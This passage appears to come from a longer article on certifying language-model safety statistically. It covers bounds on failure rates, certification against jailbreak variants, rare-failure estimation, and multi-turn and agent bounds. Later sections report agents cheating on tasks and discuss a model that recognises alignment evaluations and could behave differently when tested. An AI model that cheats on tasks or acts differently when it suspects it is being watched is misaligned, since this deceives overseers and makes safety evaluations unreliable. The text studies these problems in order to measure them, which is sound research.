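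There is no agreed distribution of prompts, and small differences in wording can change a model's response. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes of syntax make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. Some users are attackers, who look for prompts with a high q(x) and can repeat them. If q(x) is 0.1%, an attacker who tries the prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, however small the average p is.

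### Typing errors

The closest counterpart to a local robustness certificate concerns small changes to a sentence. Levy and colleagues applied RoMA, which uses a normal curve to infer failure rates, to two classifiers that decide whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Both are based on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The researchers imitated typing errors by replacing characters with other letters.

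Tests on 500 altered versions of each of 500 sentences gave estimated robustness of 94.44% for one classifier and 93.94% for the other. An exhaustive check of the replacements in all 1,821 test sentences gave 94.61% and 93.84%.

The scores had failed RoMA's normality test even after the transformation, so the method's guarantee did not apply. The close agreement was shown only for common failures (about 6% of the altered sentences), as in RoMA's comparison with exact counts for small networks. The exhaustive check was feasible because a sentence of 100 letters has only 2,500 single-letter replacements. There would be about 2.5 billion ways to replace three letters.

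### Certificates over families of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the input distribution with a program that generates prompts. The program starts from a set of prompts that differ only in, say, the gender of the person mentioned, and puts the same random text in front of each. The property to be certified is that a bias detector finds no disparity between the model's answers. The researchers draw 50 such sets of prompts and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that the property holds.

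Some of the random text mixes instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safety training. On 250 sets of prompts about professions, GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.8% of the time without added text and 99.9% with one well-known jailbreak. With the random mixtures, the interval averaged 80% to 96%. Passing a test with one jailbreak was therefore poor evidence that the model would pass with variations on it. For these prompts, the detector agreed with human judges only 76% of the time, and drawing more samples would not correct its mistakes.

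In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to conversations. For each of 68 dangerous goals, they generated 100 related questions and sampled 50 conversations by each of several methods. A conversation counts as a failure if GPT-4o judges that any answer reveals the dangerous information. The table shows 95% intervals for the probability that a conversation fails, as medians over the 40 cybercrime goals.

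| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Path through related questions | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

No single way of sampling conversations is the most conservative for every model. Adaptive questions were the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4, while random questions with jailbreaks were the hardest for DeepSeek-R1.

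Nova Premier's interval of 0 to 7.1% is the best result possible with 50 conversations. With no failures, the upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Showing that the failure rate is at most 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure. It is easier to show with a small sample that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of 72% is strong evidence of a serious weakness, even though the conversations are not typical of ordinary users.

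### Proving bounds for a single prompt

For a single prompt, a proof is possible if the model's token probabilities are available. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and an answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The total probability of the harmful answers found so far is a lower bound on q(x), with no sampling error.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the model's internal activations to search the most suspicious branches first. In one experiment, they tested a dangerous request on Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Random sampling found no harmful answer and gave an interval for q(x) from 0 to 5.2%, while the tree search proved that q(x) was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. This refutes any claim that the model never gives a harmful answer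 to the request, but a lower bound cannot show that harmful answers are rare enough. The judge was a list of forbidden terms, so an answer that merely mentioned one counted as harmful.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that also computes upper bounds, by tracking the part of the tree it has not yet explored. This resembles box splitting, with undecided answers in place of undecided boxes. Its developers tested it on five open-weight models and three safety tasks. Long answers are likely to be difficult, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁴⁰ answers of 128 tokens.

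The two approaches can work together. In an example from *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, the certifier draws 50 random jailbreak texts and uses BEAVER to bound the chance that the model keeps an email address private when given each one. The only sampling error then comes from the choice of jailbreak texts.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A service that answers a billion prompts a day would give 1,000 harmful answers daily at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per prompt. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced low-probability estimation for language models in 2024 to study events this rare. They estimated how often a small model would choose a particular next token on randomly drawn prompts, using tokens whose true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the model's activations, and both worked better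 than plain sampling.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, draw k answers from the altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated q(x) = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

Here h(yᵢ) is 1 if answer yᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the answer's probability under the original model, and Q is its probability under the altered one. The method can estimate rates of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt. But at a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 answers contain one harmful answer on average, so this comparison cannot confirm much lower estimates. Harmless rewording of a prompt could change its estimated rate by several orders of magnitude.

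In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rare behaviour from a small test. They estimate q(x) for each test prompt, then use extreme value theory to predict the highest q(x) among up to 1,000 times as many prompts. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the measured values. Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates of q(x) to predict the average and worst-case harm on new prompts. Such forecasts depend on the new prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Nazeri and colleagues also point out that the methods of Wu and Hilton and of Jones and colleagues do not guarantee accuracy.

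*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that approaches rare failures in stages, as in adaptive multilevel splitting. RareTrap doesn't need access to the tested model's weights. It uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, so the prompt distribution is explicit but artificial. With as few as 200 runs, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

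### Agents with memory

An agent acts repeatedly, and its next action may depend on what it remembers. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in small agents that move around a grid. These agents are not language models. Each stores its memory as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. For a given situation, the researchers' tool, RNN-ProVe, estimates what share of the possible hidden states leads to a bad action:

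1. Record the hidden states that occur in each situation during training.
2. Train a classifier to separate feasible hidden states from those that no real history would produce.
3. Draw random hidden states, keep the ones the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to a violation.

With confidence 1 − α, the stated error is at most ê + ε₁ + ε₂, where ê is the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, ε₁ allows for sampling error in measuring that rate, and ε₂ allows for sampling error in counting violations. If α is split equally between the two allowances, Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(4/α)/(2t²) as the number of samples needed to keep either one to t. For example, if ê is 1%, keeping the total to 5 percentage points leaves 2 for each allowance, which requires about 10,400 samples each at 99.9% confidence.

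| Grid | Slower method based on linear bounds | RNN-ProVe, with error at 99% confidence | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% | 1.42% ± 1.0 points | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 13.37% ± 1.05 points | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 points | 4.94% |

Removing impossible memories matters, but for the largest grid, the guarantee only rules out violation rates above 3.4%. The classifier may also distort the result more than the formula allows. In that experiment it accepted only 13% of the sampled states, so if it wrongly accepted 1.6% of all sampled states, about one in eight accepted states would be infeasible. The method also weights all feasible memories equally, so its result is not the share of real runs that fail.

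Longer conversations weaken the bounds for language models. If each turn is safe with probability at least 99% regardless of the earlier turns, the probability that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe is at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by grouping similar turns and tracking how the safety margin changes. In tests on six models, measured safety was higher than the certified bounds.

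For an agent that attempts a task with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each one. At 97.5% confidence, its success rate could still be as high as 8.8% at every step.

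If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support a completion probability of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support this limit for only 10 attempts.

Both limits assume that the success rate at each step is never higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. We cannot check this assumption with the test, and a limit on the average success rate is not enough. Suppose that every attempt succeeds in 1% of deployments and none succeeds in the rest. An agent that keeps its progress would then complete a two-step task in two attempts 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% if attempts were independent.

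### What would a published misbehaviour rate certify?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These are observed rates, and calculating an upper bound on the true rate also requires the number of independent runs. If the 0.8% came from 8 cases in 1,000 runs, the upper bound at 99% confidence would be 1.7% per run. Showing with the same confidence that the true rate is at most 1% would take about 13,000 runs, if the observed rate stayed at 0.8%.

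More runs would not make the scenarios more representative. If the runs were spread evenly and all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating came from one scenario, it would have cheated in 20% of that scenario's runs. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks and none of them led to cheating, up to 17% of real tasks could still lead to it, at 99% confidence. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models on these scenarios than for predicting how often a model will cheat in use.

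A certificate would also need a tolerated failure rate, and Levy and Perl observe that no major regulatory framework for AI specifies one. As in aviation, the rate should depend on how severe the failure is, since cheating on a programming exercise is less serious than breaking into another company's computers.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation, test runs are not a representative sample of its behaviour in deployment. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of one model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

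Suppose a model never misbehaves in runs it classifies as tests and misbehaves in 2% of other runs. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, the measured misbehavior rate is 4% × 2% = 0.08%. If it classifies only 10% of real runs as tests, the rate in use is 90% × 2% = 1.8%, more than 20 times as high. A larger test of the same kind would only make the 0.08% estimate more precise.

Excluding the runs in which the model suspected a test would leave only about 184 of the 4,603. If none of those failed, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below 2.5%. Even that requires identifying those runs, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

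More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Eshra and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that estimates misbehaviour rates in contexts resembling real use, but its estimates become imprecise when the misbehaviour is very rare. Developers can also monitor a sample of real conversations after release. They then do not need to guess the distribution of prompts, but by that stage a failure can already do harm.
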